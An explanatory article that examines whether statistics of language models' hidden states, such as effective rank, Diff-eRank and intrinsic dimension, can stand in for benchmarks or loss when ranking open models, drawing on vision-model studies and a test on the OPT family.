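# Can intrinsic representation measures replace benchmarks for comparing open language models?

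## What are intrinsic representation measures, and what would they replace?

An intrinsic representation measure is a number researchers compute from a language model's internal activity while it processes ordinary text. This activity consists of long lists of numbers that the model produces before each prediction. Anyone can read these lists in an open model, because anyone can download its trained weights. Some researchers think the lists' statistical properties reflect how capable the model is. If they are right, people choosing between open models could skip much of the benchmark testing they now rely on.

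Benchmarks test language models on a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is often the share of answers that the rule marks correct. Somebody has to write the tasks and the answer key. Test questions also leak into training data, which can raise a score without any gain in ability. Different benchmarks also rank models differently, so a substitute has no single ranking to reproduce. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) examines published scores for eight open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Mistral-7B beat Qwen-1.5B on a test of instruction following (55.0% to 44.8%) and a set of hard reasoning tasks (22.9% to 19.8%), but scored slightly lower on a knowledge test (19.1% to 20.0%).

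### From tokens to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its basic task is to predict the next one. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), plausible continuations of "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully" include "blue", "green" and "clear", but not "refrigerator".

The model first looks up a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, for each token in the text. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the process as a running sum, in which each layer adds something to the vector it receives. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), with h for the vector and ℓ for the number of the layer,

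h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ).

The attention term brings in information from the tokens up to and including the current one, so "bank" gets a different vector after "river" than after "savings". The feed-forward term transforms the vector at each position separately. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, or representation.

After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, a table of weights with one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives one score for each possible next token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With a vocabulary of three tokens, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

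### Loss is label-free too

Given these probabilities, we can grade a model without an answer key by checking how much probability it gave to each token that actually came next in a text. Loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Lower is better for both. For example, if a model gives the three actual next tokens in a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the negative natural logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, the loss is 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. The model would get the same perplexity if it split its probability evenly among four tokens each time, with the actual next token always among them.

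Loss needs no human labels, because the text itself supplies the correct next tokens. Needing no labels is therefore an advantage of intrinsic measures over benchmarks, but not over loss. Intrinsic measures also save little computation, since getting the loss from a model's final hidden states takes only a matrix multiplication and a softmax. To be worth using, an intrinsic measure has to rank models better than loss does, work where loss fails, or reveal something that loss leaves out.

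Papers use "intrinsic" in different ways, which can obscure the rivalry between representation measures and loss. Wei, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Diff-eRank*, acknowledge that loss and perplexity require no labels but call them "extrinsic" because they grade predictions, and reserve "intrinsic" for statistics of hidden states. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) applies "intrinsic evaluation" to perplexity. The narrower usage of Wei and colleagues, widened to include statistics of a model's weights, is more helpful because it keeps loss separate from the measures that would compete with it.

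Loss is a serious alternative to representation measures for comparing models. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared models' average benchmark scores in knowledge, coding and mathematics with their bits per character on raw text, and found an almost linear relation. Bits per character is a form of loss that sums the negative base-2 logarithms of the token probabilities and divides by the number of characters instead of tokens. It uses characters because models split text differently. One model may treat "unbelievable" as a single token while another splits it into three, so an average per token means different things for the two. For similar reasons, *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) warns against comparing perplexities between different models, and limits its own comparison to Qwen3 models, which share training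 data and vocabulary.

*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) later tested code models and found that the relation between compression and code intelligence was logarithmic rather than linear. This makes little difference if the goal is only to rank models, since a curve that always rises or always falls preserves their order.

Loss does not always predict how well a model performs on tasks. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compressed financial language models by several methods and tested whether perplexity on Wikipedia text predicted the harm. Perplexity ranked the methods correctly for classification tasks but not for numerical questions, where GPTQ did worse than AWQ throughout despite having better perplexity. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) found only a slight correlation between training loss and the ability to handle long documents. These gaps leave room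 for another measure, but part of the problem is that a single number cannot describe a model that has kept one skill and lost another. An intrinsic measure that gives a single number has the same problem.

### Counting the directions in use

Each hidden state is a vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per entry. Most intrinsic measures are based on whether the points for a text spread through the whole space or lie mostly along a few directions.

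To illustrate the procedure, suppose a toy model has only two numbers per hidden state, and four tokens have the hidden states (5, 2), (1, 2), (3, 3) and (3, 1). Their mean is (3, 2). Subtracting it removes what the tokens have in common and leaves (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The next step is to compute the covariance matrix, a table of how much each entry of the hidden state varies and how much each pair of entries varies together. Here the first entry has a variance of 2, the second has a variance of 0.5, and their covariance is 0.

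Each eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is the variance along one of a set of perpendicular directions, chosen so that variation along one is uncorrelated with variation along the others. The full list of eigenvalues is the spectrum. In the toy case, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0.5. Dividing each by their sum gives shares of 0.8 and 0.2 of the total variance.

The shares add up to 1, as probabilities do, so the formula for the entropy of a probability distribution applies to them:

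H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … ).

This is the matrix entropy, H. It is zero when one direction carries all the variance and highest when every direction carries the same amount. Its exponential, the effective rank, expresses the entropy as a number of directions. For the toy model, H is 0.50 and the effective rank is about 1.65.

Roy and Vetterli introduced the effective rank for problems in signal processing in their 2007 paper *The Effective Rank*. The ordinary rank of a matrix is a whole number that counts every direction with any variance, however small. Roy and Vetterli proved that the effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and that it stays the same when the matrix is rotated or multiplied by a constant. In their example, which uses a matrix for four variables with an adjustable correlation, setting the correlation to 0.5 leaves the ordinary rank at 4 but lowers the effective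 rank to about 3.1.

A close relative is the participation ratio, the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. With shares in place of raw eigenvalues this is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. The two counts agree at the extremes and part company in between:

| Shares of variance | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
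| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 2.83 | 2.67 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.56 | 1.92 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the third row, the entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 3 × 0.1 × 2.303, or 0.94, and its exponential is 2.56. The squared shares sum to 0.52, of which the largest direction contributes 0.49, so the participation ratio is 1/0.52, or 1.92. Squaring gives large eigenvalues more weight, so the participation ratio never exceeds the exponential of the entropy. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) places both measures in one family of entropies, S(α) = log(Σ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α). As α approaches 1, S(α) approaches the matrix entropy above, and at α = 2 its exponential is the participation ratio.

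Neither number is a reliable count of the ideas or features that a model has learned. Del Giudice (2020) explains in *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists, that these indices summarise all the variation in the data without separating signal from noise. Adding random noise to a set of correlated variables weakens the correlations and raises the value. The definition also doesn't establish whether a higher value is good or bad in a language model.

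### Same name, different number

The recipe leaves several choices open, and researchers make different ones. Wei and colleagues scale every centred hidden state to length 1 before they form the covariance matrix. In the toy model, this puts the four points at the same distance from the centre, which changes the shares to 0.5 and 0.5 and raises the effective rank from 1.65 to 2. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) applies the effective-rank formula to the table of hidden states rather than to its covariance matrix. For centred data, this is equivalent to taking the square root of each eigenvalue before normalising, so the spectrum 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 gives an effective rank of about 3.58 instead of 2.56. Chakraborty and colleagues divide the effective rank by its largest possible value, so theirs lies between 0 and 1.

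The result also depends on which hidden states are used. Wei and colleagues compute a matrix for each sentence, average the entropies over sentences and exponentiate the average; Chakraborty and colleagues pool the tokens of 100 prompts into one matrix. A 20-token sentence cannot give an effective rank above 19, however wide the model, because 20 points around their own mean span at most 19 directions. Both groups use the last layer for their main results, but it is not an obvious default. Skean and colleagues tested every layer on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts, and found that some middle layer nearly always did better than the last one.

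Sample size is a further trap. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, showed that the usual estimate of the participation ratio runs low when the sample is small. If one can read every entry of the hidden state, as with an open model, their approximation reduces to

1/estimate ≈ 1/(number of samples) + 1/(true value).

For a model with a true value of 200, the estimate would be about 67 with 100 samples and about 196 with 10,000. Chun and colleagues offer a corrected estimator, which they tested on a language model among other data. In practice, figures from two papers are rarely comparable, and even within one study, every model has to be measured on the same text, at the same layer and with the same number of tokens.

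### Hidden states, weights and outputs

Effective rank is computed from a matrix, and a language model contains more than one kind. The weights, including the unembedding matrix, stay fixed after training, so one can compute their spectra without running any text. Hidden states exist only while the model processes text, so measurements of them depend on the text chosen. Some measures don't use the spectrum. Representation dispersion, for example, is the average pairwise cosine distance between the hidden states of different texts.

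Measures of output probabilities are a separate category. Chakraborty and colleagues report effective rank and participation ratio alongside the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. Next-token entropy and matrix entropy share a formula but are otherwise largely unrelated. Next-token entropy also differs from loss, because it measures only how concentrated the probabilities are, while loss depends on the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next in the text. A model that puts 99% of its probability on the wrong token therefore has low next-token entropy and high loss.

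### When two rankings agree

Most tests of these measures ask whether they put models in the same order as benchmarks do. The usual yardstick is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree fully and −1 when they are reversed. With n models and no ties, it equals 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Take five invented models:

| Model | Benchmark score | Intrinsic measure | Benchmark rank | Measure rank |
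|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 38 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 68 | 41 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 52 | 22 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 40 | 15 | 5 | 5 |

Models A and B each differ by one place, so D is 2 and the coefficient is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. This is high even though the measure ranks the wrong model first. If it had swapped models D and E at the bottom instead, the coefficient would also have been 0.9, but someone looking for the best model would still have found it.

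A high rank correlation across only a few models can also arise by chance. Five models have 120 possible orderings, and five of those give a correlation of 0.9 or more, so an uninformative measure would do this about 4% of the time. The sign of the correlation depends on whether higher or lower scores are meant to be better. Lower is meant to be better on Matrix Nuclear-Norm, a faster substitute for matrix entropy, so agreement with benchmarks gives a negative coefficient.

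High correlation coefficients are easier to get when the models vary widely. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether small models could still define rare words after their weights were rounded to very few bits. Across nine of the most heavily rounded versions, the rise in perplexity and the loss of definitions had a rank correlation of 0.96, because both grew with the overall damage. The paper still cautions that perplexity is poorly suited to isolating the loss of one narrow ability, because common tokens dominate it.

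### Three jobs a measure might do

How closely an intrinsic measure must agree with benchmarks depends on what the measure is for. The most ambitious use is to replace benchmarks, so that people rank and choose models by the measure alone. People choosing among open models usually compare models from several developers, and the leading candidates tend to be close together. A replacement would have to rank those candidates correctly, not just separate a tiny model from a large one. It would also have to do at least as well as loss.

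Screening is less demanding. Suppose a team has 40 candidate models and can afford to run full benchmarks on eight. A measure that keeps the best candidate among the eight is useful even if it ranks the rest in the wrong order, because the team still uses benchmarks to make the final decision. Rank correlation over all 40 is therefore a rather poor guide to how useful a measure is for screening. The team needs to know how often using the measure would lead them to discard a model they should have kept, and whether using loss or a small sample of benchmark questions would lead to fewer such mistakes for the same money.

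Wei and colleagues propose Diff-eRank, which subtracts a trained model's effective rank from that of its untrained version, as a way to evaluate models, and they look for agreement with loss and accuracy. Chakraborty and colleagues want a measure to describe something that benchmarks do not show, and they explicitly present their profiles as a complement to benchmark accuracy. Their example is Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B, which score about the same on hard reasoning tasks although Qwen-3B has a much lower effective rank and participation ratio. For this purpose, disagreement with benchmarks is not a failure, since a measure that reproduced the benchmark ranking would add little to it.

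But a difference in internal geometry is only worth reporting if it goes with some difference in what the models do. To look for one, Chakraborty and colleagues built a test in which models complete symbol patterns. They found that models with lower participation ratios did better on it, with a Pearson correlation of −0.79 (calculated from the values, not their ranks). That is a fairly strong association, but it rests on eight models and a task the researchers designed with the measure in mind, and the p-value of 0.02 isn't corrected for the number of correlations they tried.

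## Why might internal statistics predict benchmark scores?

People who want to replace benchmarks object that these tests need labelled answers and computing time, and that their questions can leak into training data. They also claim that good models share some internal structure, which a statistic can detect without labels. If they are right, models could be ranked by running each one over some ordinary text.

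The complaint about the cost of benchmarking is fair. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes teams that have many variants of a model, few labelled examples from their own field, and no budget to test every variant. But measuring each variant's loss would meet the same need.

Avoiding leakage is a weaker reason to prefer internal statistics over benchmarks than it looks, because hidden states depend on the text, and the model may have seen that text in training. Wei and colleagues computed Diff-eRank partly on Wikipedia and OpenWebText2, which they describe as pre-training datasets. For two question-answering benchmarks, they gave the model each question with its correct answer from the answer key. A tester could avoid leaks by using text written after the models' training ended, but measuring loss on that text would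 avoid them equally well.

The case for predicting benchmark scores from internal statistics rests mostly on the claim that good models share internal structure. Wei and colleagues start from what they call a famous belief, that larger models find more "shared hidden structures" in data by removing redundant information. These structures are what the data samples have in common. Ranking models also requires assuming that good models from different developers resemble each other in the chosen statistic, but two models could capture the same regularities of English and still arrange their hidden states quite differently.

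An internal statistic is loosely associated with benchmark scores if better models tend to have higher (or lower) values on average. It can replace benchmarks only if the direction is known in advance, the same relation holds for every candidate, and other influences on the statistic are small compared with the gaps between the leading models. Suppose two points of accuracy correspond to a change of 5 in effective rank, while differences in training recipe shift effective rank by 15. The correlation could still be high across models that span 40 points of accuracy, but the recipe would often decide the order of two leading models that are two points apart.

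### Compression and collapse

Even the direction is in dispute, because there are two theories of what training should do to hidden states.

On the compression view, an untrained network scatters its hidden states more or less at random, and training organises them. Wei and colleagues liken this to noise reduction. Training removes variation that doesn't help the model, so the hidden states settle into fewer directions and the effective rank falls. A better model should therefore have a lower effective rank. Diff-eRank measures how far effective rank falls during training, so it can order models differently than the final effective rank does. If training lowers effective rank from 12 to 8 in model A and from 15 to 10 in model B, B has the higher Diff-eRank (5 against 4) even though A has the lower effective rank.

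The anti-collapse view focuses on the opposite failure, which is losing too much information. A network that gives every input the same vector loses all information about the input, and one that uses very few directions probably loses too much. On this view, a better model should spread its states over more directions and so have a higher effective rank.

*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) supports this view with Cover's theorem, a 1965 result about linear classifiers, which separate classes with flat boundaries. The theorem implies that a linear classifier can separate the same number of points in more ways when they have more dimensions. For example, there are 16 ways to give each of four points one of two labels. If the points lie on a line, a single cut can separate the two labels in 8 of those cases. If they lie in a plane, with no three on one line, a straight line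 can do so in 14. In three dimensions, a plane can do so in all 16, provided that the four points don't all lie in one plane.

A linear classifier cannot add directions that its input lacks, so low-rank vectors limit what it can do. Garrido and colleagues show that the best possible accuracy on the training examples rises with rank, and levels off once the rank exceeds the number of classes. A language model's unembedding matrix is also a linear classifier, with one class per vocabulary token. A vocabulary usually has far more tokens than a hidden state has dimensions, so the best possible accuracy would not level off in a language model. But the result only covers the best possible accuracy on training examples, which noisy directions also raise.

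Language models also show evidence of spreading. Li and colleagues collected 500 groups of 100 Wikipedia passages, with the passages in each group all leading up to the same ten-word phrase. They followed the hidden states of these passages through the training of a LLaMA model with about a billion parameters. As the loss fell, the hidden states moved farther apart, both between groups and within them.

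This doesn't refute Wei and colleagues, because they compared the tokens inside one sentence, while Li and colleagues took one vector per passage and compared passages. A model might draw the tokens of a sentence together and still push different passages apart. Cosine distance also doesn't measure how many directions the hidden states use. The average distance is about 1 if half the states point one way and half point exactly the opposite way, but it is also about 1 if the states are scattered at random over hundreds of directions.

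The disagreement over whether high or low values are better is still a problem for ranking models. A researcher who settles it by looking at benchmark scores has used labels, and any agreement between the measure and those scores is weaker evidence than a prediction made beforehand.

### RankMe and its origin in vision

The anti-collapse measures come from computer vision, where researchers needed them more. In one common kind of self-supervised learning, a network learns to give similar vectors to two altered copies of an unlabelled photograph, such as two different crops. It could do this by giving every photograph the same vector. He and Ozay (2022) call this feature collapse in *Exploring the Gap between Collapsed & Whitened Features in Self-Supervised Learning*. Training methods therefore include something to prevent collapse, and the resulting loss is a poor guide to how useful the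 vectors are. Researchers usually test usefulness by training a linear classifier on the vectors of labelled images, which is known as a linear probe.

A vision measure could therefore be useful just by outperforming an uninformative loss, but in a language model the same measure would have to outperform a much more informative one.

RankMe is the effective rank of the table of vectors that a network produces for a sample of images (25,600 in the original study). Garrido and colleagues trained 110 models with five methods and tested RankMe on them using 11 datasets. They varied one training setting at a time and kept the value that gave the highest RankMe. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the accuracy of the chosen models was on average less than half a percentage point below that of models chosen with the labels.

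High rank was necessary for good performance but did not guarantee it. On a dataset of car photographs, the best model trained with VICReg, one of the five methods, did not have the highest rank. Garrido and colleagues advise using RankMe only to compare runs of the same method, because other things also affect performance. This advice rules out the comparison people want to make when they choose between open language models from several developers.

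### The slope of the spectrum

Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues, in *α-ReQ*, measure how quickly the eigenvalues shrink. They sort the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and fit a power law,

λⱼ ∝ j^(−α),

where j is the position in the list. With logarithmic axes this is a straight line, and α is its steepness. If α is 0, every direction has the same variance. If α is 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and if α is 2, it has a hundredth.

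They claim that the best representations have an α close to 1. If so, a spectrum that is too steep would need more spread and one that is too flat would need more compression, so each of the two theories would be right on one side of the optimum. Their theoretical argument is about a linear model trained on the vectors in small steps. With a steep spectrum, the model learns very slowly along the directions with little variance, and training time grows as N^α for N examples. With a flat spectrum, more of the variance lies in the tail, and the upper bound on the error for new examples gets worse.

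These results imply that α should be neither too large nor too small, but they don't identify 1 as the best value. That value comes from a theorem about linear regression in infinitely many dimensions, and from recordings of the visual cortex in mice and macaques, where the variances fell off roughly as 1/j. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues, 2022) found spectra of this kind in several types of image model. An α near 1 was associated with robustness to wrong labels during fine-tuning.

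Much of the evidence in *α-ReQ* comes from comparing layers of the same networks. Deeper layers had an α closer to 1 and gave better accuracy, but any property that changes steadily with depth would show a similar correlation. The experiment more relevant to choosing models compared networks trained with one method, Barlow Twins, under different settings. α still correlated with accuracy where the training loss no longer did, and computing it took about a fifteenth as long as training a linear probe.

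Agrawal and colleagues also explain why no measure of this type can be sufficient. Shuffling a set of good vectors so that each image gets another image's vector leaves the cloud of points and its α unchanged, but a classifier can no longer predict the right label from an image's vector. Effective rank and intrinsic dimension also stay the same, since they too depend only on the cloud. Such a measure can detect a model whose hidden states have a bad shape, but it can't rank models whose hidden states all have a good one.

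### LiDAR

In *LiDAR*, Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) object that the spectrum is too easy to change. Multiplying all the vectors by a suitable matrix can give them almost any spectrum, and even a random network can have a high effective rank. Their measure is meant to count only the directions that carry information about the image.

To compute it, they take a set of images and make several altered copies of each. Σb is the covariance of the images' average vectors, and Σw is the covariance of the copies around their own image's average. LiDAR is the effective rank of

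Σw^(−1/2) Σb Σw^(−1/2).

A direction counts more if it separates different images and changes little between altered copies of the same image.

Thilak and colleagues report Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For I-JEPA, a method that learns by predicting hidden parts of an image, RankMe had a τ of 0.58 with probe accuracy and LiDAR had 0.82. This means RankMe ordered about 79% of the pairs the same way as probe accuracy, and LiDAR about 91%.

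A second I-JEPA experiment used 20 randomly drawn sets of training settings. This time a version of RankMe computed on altered images had the highest τ, at 0.90, but it led to the worst choice of model. The model it ranked first had an accuracy of 53.4%, while the best model reached 69.0%. LiDAR had a τ of 0.84 or 0.86, depending on which of I-JEPA's two networks supplied the vectors, and the models it ranked first reached 61.2% and 66.9%.

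LiDAR sometimes correlated negatively with accuracy for models trained with VICReg when their vectors were long. It also depends on how each training method makes its altered copies. Thilak and colleagues say this makes comparisons between methods difficult, and they compared only models trained with the same method.

### Intrinsic dimension

Effective rank counts straight directions, but data can lie on a curved surface. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) describes intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of coordinates needed to specify a data point with little loss of information. A thread wound through a room extends in all three directions, but one number, the distance along the thread, is enough to locate any point on it.

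Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, estimate this number from each point's two nearest neighbours. Let r₁ and r₂ be the distances to them, and let μ = r₂/r₁. If the points have roughly constant density nearby, the share of points with a ratio below μ is

F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d),

where d is the intrinsic dimension. Setting F to one half gives a median ratio of 2^(1/d). This is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a sheet and 1.07 in ten dimensions. The second neighbour is hardly farther away than the first when there are many directions to move in. In a test with 2,500 points on a rolled-up sheet in three-dimensional space, the method gave 2.01.

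Noise and sample size affect the estimated dimension. Facco and colleagues added slight noise in 20 directions to a flat sheet. With about 1,000 points, the estimate was 2, but it rose as they added points, because the nearest neighbours became so close that the noise mattered. For neural networks, *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) cites a proof that, under a mild condition on the layers, the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. Nearest-neighbour estimates can still rise, because layers stretch the distances between points.

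*Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) found that image classifiers with a lower intrinsic dimension in their last hidden layer were more accurate on new images. Linear estimates of dimension did not show this pattern, and neither did networks trained on random labels. The finding suggests how compression and spread could both be good. Like a tangled thread, a good representation might need few coordinates and still extend in many directions, which would give it a low intrinsic dimension and a high effective rank.

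### A test on 260 vision models

Most studies behind these measures tested one proposal on a narrow set of models. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, compared seven measures on 260 vision models. Nearly all the models came from public repositories, so the comparison is close to the situation of someone choosing an open model. They took vectors from the last layer, fitted a simple linear classifier on each of six image datasets, and checked whether each measure ranked the models in the same order as their accuracy did. They repeated the test with a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image.

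Their tables give Spearman's rank correlation. Besides α-ReQ, RankMe and intrinsic dimension, the study covers NE-Sum (the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue), the condition number (the largest singular value divided by the smallest) and Self-Cluster, which is 0 for vectors spread evenly over a sphere and 1 if they all coincide. The seventh, diffusion spectral entropy, was almost an exact mirror image of Self-Cluster. These are the correlations with the accuracy of the linear classifier over all the models, with brackets around values that were not statistically significant:

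| Dataset | RankMe | NE-Sum | Condition number | Self-Cluster | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.33 | (−0.18) | −0.60 |
| ImageNet (objects) | 0.22 | (0.10) | (0.16) | (−0.09) | −0.63 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.27 | −0.30 | −0.37 |
| Flowers-102 (species) | (0.09) | 0.41 | (0.15) | −0.26 | −0.76 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.37 | −0.27 | −0.18 |
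| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.42 | −0.26 | 0.55 | (0.09) | −0.21 |

Intrinsic dimension was the only measure that correlated significantly with accuracy on every dataset. Models with lower values tended to be more accurate, as Ansuini and colleagues had found, but the correlation ranged from −0.76 for flowers to −0.18 for scenes. The ImageNet row calls for some caution because most of the models had been trained on ImageNet. The condition number seemed to predict accuracy mostly because the linear classifier's calculations depend on it directly. With the nearest-image classifier, its correlation with accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.33 to 0.04.

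α-ReQ did badly. Its correlations were close to zero on most datasets, and they depended on which eigenvalues went into the line fit. On Flowers-102, one choice gave a correlation of 0.31 between α and accuracy, and another gave −0.29. Among models with α below 1, those closer to 1 were less accurate on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Places-365, the opposite of the original claim.

Arputharaj and colleagues then separated the models by architecture and by training objective, with large effects on the correlations. On CIFAR-100 they were:

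| Models | Number | RankMe | Self-Cluster | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 260 | 0.24 | (−0.18) | −0.60 |
| ConvNeXT | 52 | 0.82 | (0.13) | −0.81 |
| RegNet | 63 | 0.90 | −0.33 | −0.56 |
| ResNet | 64 | 0.84 | −0.76 | (−0.06) |
| Vision transformer | 55 | 0.60 | (−0.14) | −0.56 |
| Self-supervised | 32 | (0.23) | −0.81 | −0.69 |
| Supervised | 209 | 0.30 | (−0.03) | −0.56 |

RankMe correlates weakly with benchmark accuracy across all models but strongly within each architecture. To see how this can happen, suppose three models of one architecture have RankMe values of 100, 200 and 300 and accuracies of 70%, 75% and 80%. Three models of another have values of 600, 700 and 800 and accuracies of 68%, 73% and 78%. The rank correlation is 1 within each architecture but only 0.2 over all six models, because the second architecture has higher RankMe values at similar accuracy.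 Arputharaj and colleagues conclude that nobody should use these measures to rank models of different architectures together.

Width may also explain much of RankMe's success within architectures. A longer vector has room for more directions, and wider models are often more accurate anyway. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided RankMe by the vector's length, the correlation on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.82 to an insignificant 0.27 for ConvNeXT and from 0.90 to −0.54 for RegNet. Intrinsic dimension held up better when they controlled for the number of parameters. Its correlation was −0.43 on CIFAR-100, −0.67 on ImageNet, −0.66 on Flowers-102 and −0.21 on Food-101, but it disappeared on Places-365 (−0.02).

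But intrinsic dimension was also unreliable for some kinds of model. For ResNets, it had no significant correlation on four of the six datasets. For supervised models, the correlation was significant on three datasets, compared with five for self-supervised models. Self-Cluster was a strong predictor for self-supervised models on the same five datasets but useless for supervised ones, probably because many self-supervised methods explicitly push vectors apart. In those models, the statistic partly reflects how well the training worked.

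All of this evidence comes from vision models and image classification. Open language models resemble each other more than vision models do in some ways, since most are transformers trained to predict the next token. But their tasks differ from the ones tested here. Intrinsic dimension predicted performance best on object recognition and nearly failed on scene recognition, and it isn't obvious which of the two is more like answering questions or writing code.

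*Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on text, using the measures to choose a layer within a model. Its main results cover 383 combinations of model, task and setup, for models that read a whole text at once instead of predicting the next token. Always picking the best layer would have improved scores by an average of 3.00 points over using the last layer. Picking the layer with the highest effective rank gained 0.45 points, while picking the one with the highest participation ratio lost 0.71, although both measures count the directions in use. Batra and colleagues also found that how close α was to 1 mattered less than how well a power law fitted the spectrum, and their own index favours layers where a power law fits badly.

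## What did the test on the OPT models find?

Wei and colleagues tested Diff-eRank mainly on OPT, a family of open language models from Meta. The models share a design and training text, so they differ mostly in size. This removes many of the differences that weakened RankMe across vision architectures.

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) lists nine model sizes, from 125 million (125M) to 175 billion (175B) parameters. Wei and colleagues used five of them: 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B, 6.7B and 13B. They don't explain why they left out the largest models or the 350M model, which falls within their range. With only five models, adding one could change the result noticeably.

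Wei, Tan and colleagues published an earlier version of the test in January 2024, in *Large Language Model Evaluation via Matrix Entropy*. Their measure used only the trained model. They divided the matrix entropy of its hidden states by the largest value possible for vectors of that length, and read a lower result as better. Most of their tests used another model family, Cerebras-GPT. For the NeurIPS conference later that year, they replaced this measure with Diff-eRank and moved the main tests to OPT.

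### How to compute Diff-eRank

The calculation has seven steps:

1. Run a text through the trained model and keep the last layer's hidden state for every token.
2. Subtract the mean of these vectors from each of them.
3. Divide each resulting vector by its own length, so that they all have length 1.
4. Compute the covariance matrix. Because of step 3, its eigenvalues already add up to 1.
5. Compute the matrix entropy H from the eigenvalues.
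6. Do this for every text in the dataset, average the entropies, and take the exponential of the average.
7. Repeat steps 1 to 6 with an untrained copy of the model, and subtract the trained model's result from the untrained model's.

In symbols,

Diff-eRank = exp(average H, untrained) − exp(average H, trained).

Step 3 gives every token the same weight. Without it, a few tokens far from the mean could supply most of the variance.

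Step 6 amounts to taking the geometric mean of the texts' effective ranks. Suppose a dataset has two texts, with effective ranks of 20 and 80 in the untrained model and 8 and 18 in the trained one. The geometric means are 40 and 12, so Diff-eRank is 28. With ordinary averages it would be 50 − 13 = 37. Wei and colleagues tried both kinds of average on OPT. Diff-eRank rose with model size either way, but the gaps between models depended on which was used. From 6.7B to 13B, Diff-eRank rose by 0.21 with the geometric mean and by 2.43 with the ordinary average.

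The untrained copy in step 7 stands in for the network Meta started from. Wei and colleagues' published code creates it from the model's configuration, with new random weights. Another random draw would change Diff-eRank, though probably only slightly in networks this large. They don't report repeating the calculation with new draws. For OPT, they also report only the difference between the untrained and trained values, so readers can't tell whether a larger model scores higher because its trained states use fewer directions or because its untrained states use more.

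The formal definition also requires the trained model to be compute-optimal, which means that its developers chose the model size and amount of training text that give the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. The best amount of text grows with model size, but Zhang and colleagues describe a training schedule of 300 billion tokens for the whole family, which can't be the best amount for both a 125M model and one a hundred times larger. Most of the OPT models therefore don't strictly meet the definition.

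### Results on ordinary text

Wei and colleagues first computed Diff-eRank on four sets of text. They took the background passages from dolly-15k, a collection of instructions and answers written by people, and the preferred texts from hh-rlhf, which pairs a preferred chatbot reply with a rejected one. They also drew 10,000 random samples each from Wikipedia and OpenWebText2, both part of OPT's training data.

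| Text set | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dolly-15k | 54.35 | 76.39 | 83.02 | 89.60 | 89.81 |
| Wikipedia | 83.55 | 136.20 | 148.59 | 161.09 | 162.88 |
| OpenWebText2 | 103.23 | 184.76 | 205.48 | 254.30 | 262.70 |
| hh-rlhf | 53.02 | 76.44 | 82.82 | 90.41 | 93.30 |

Diff-eRank rises with each increase in model size on all four text sets. If it had no relation to size, the chance of five models falling in rising order on any one set would be 1 in 120. Agreement across the four sets is weaker evidence than four independent tests would be, because all four use the same five models, and a model with a high value on Wikipedia is likely to have a high value on other English text too.

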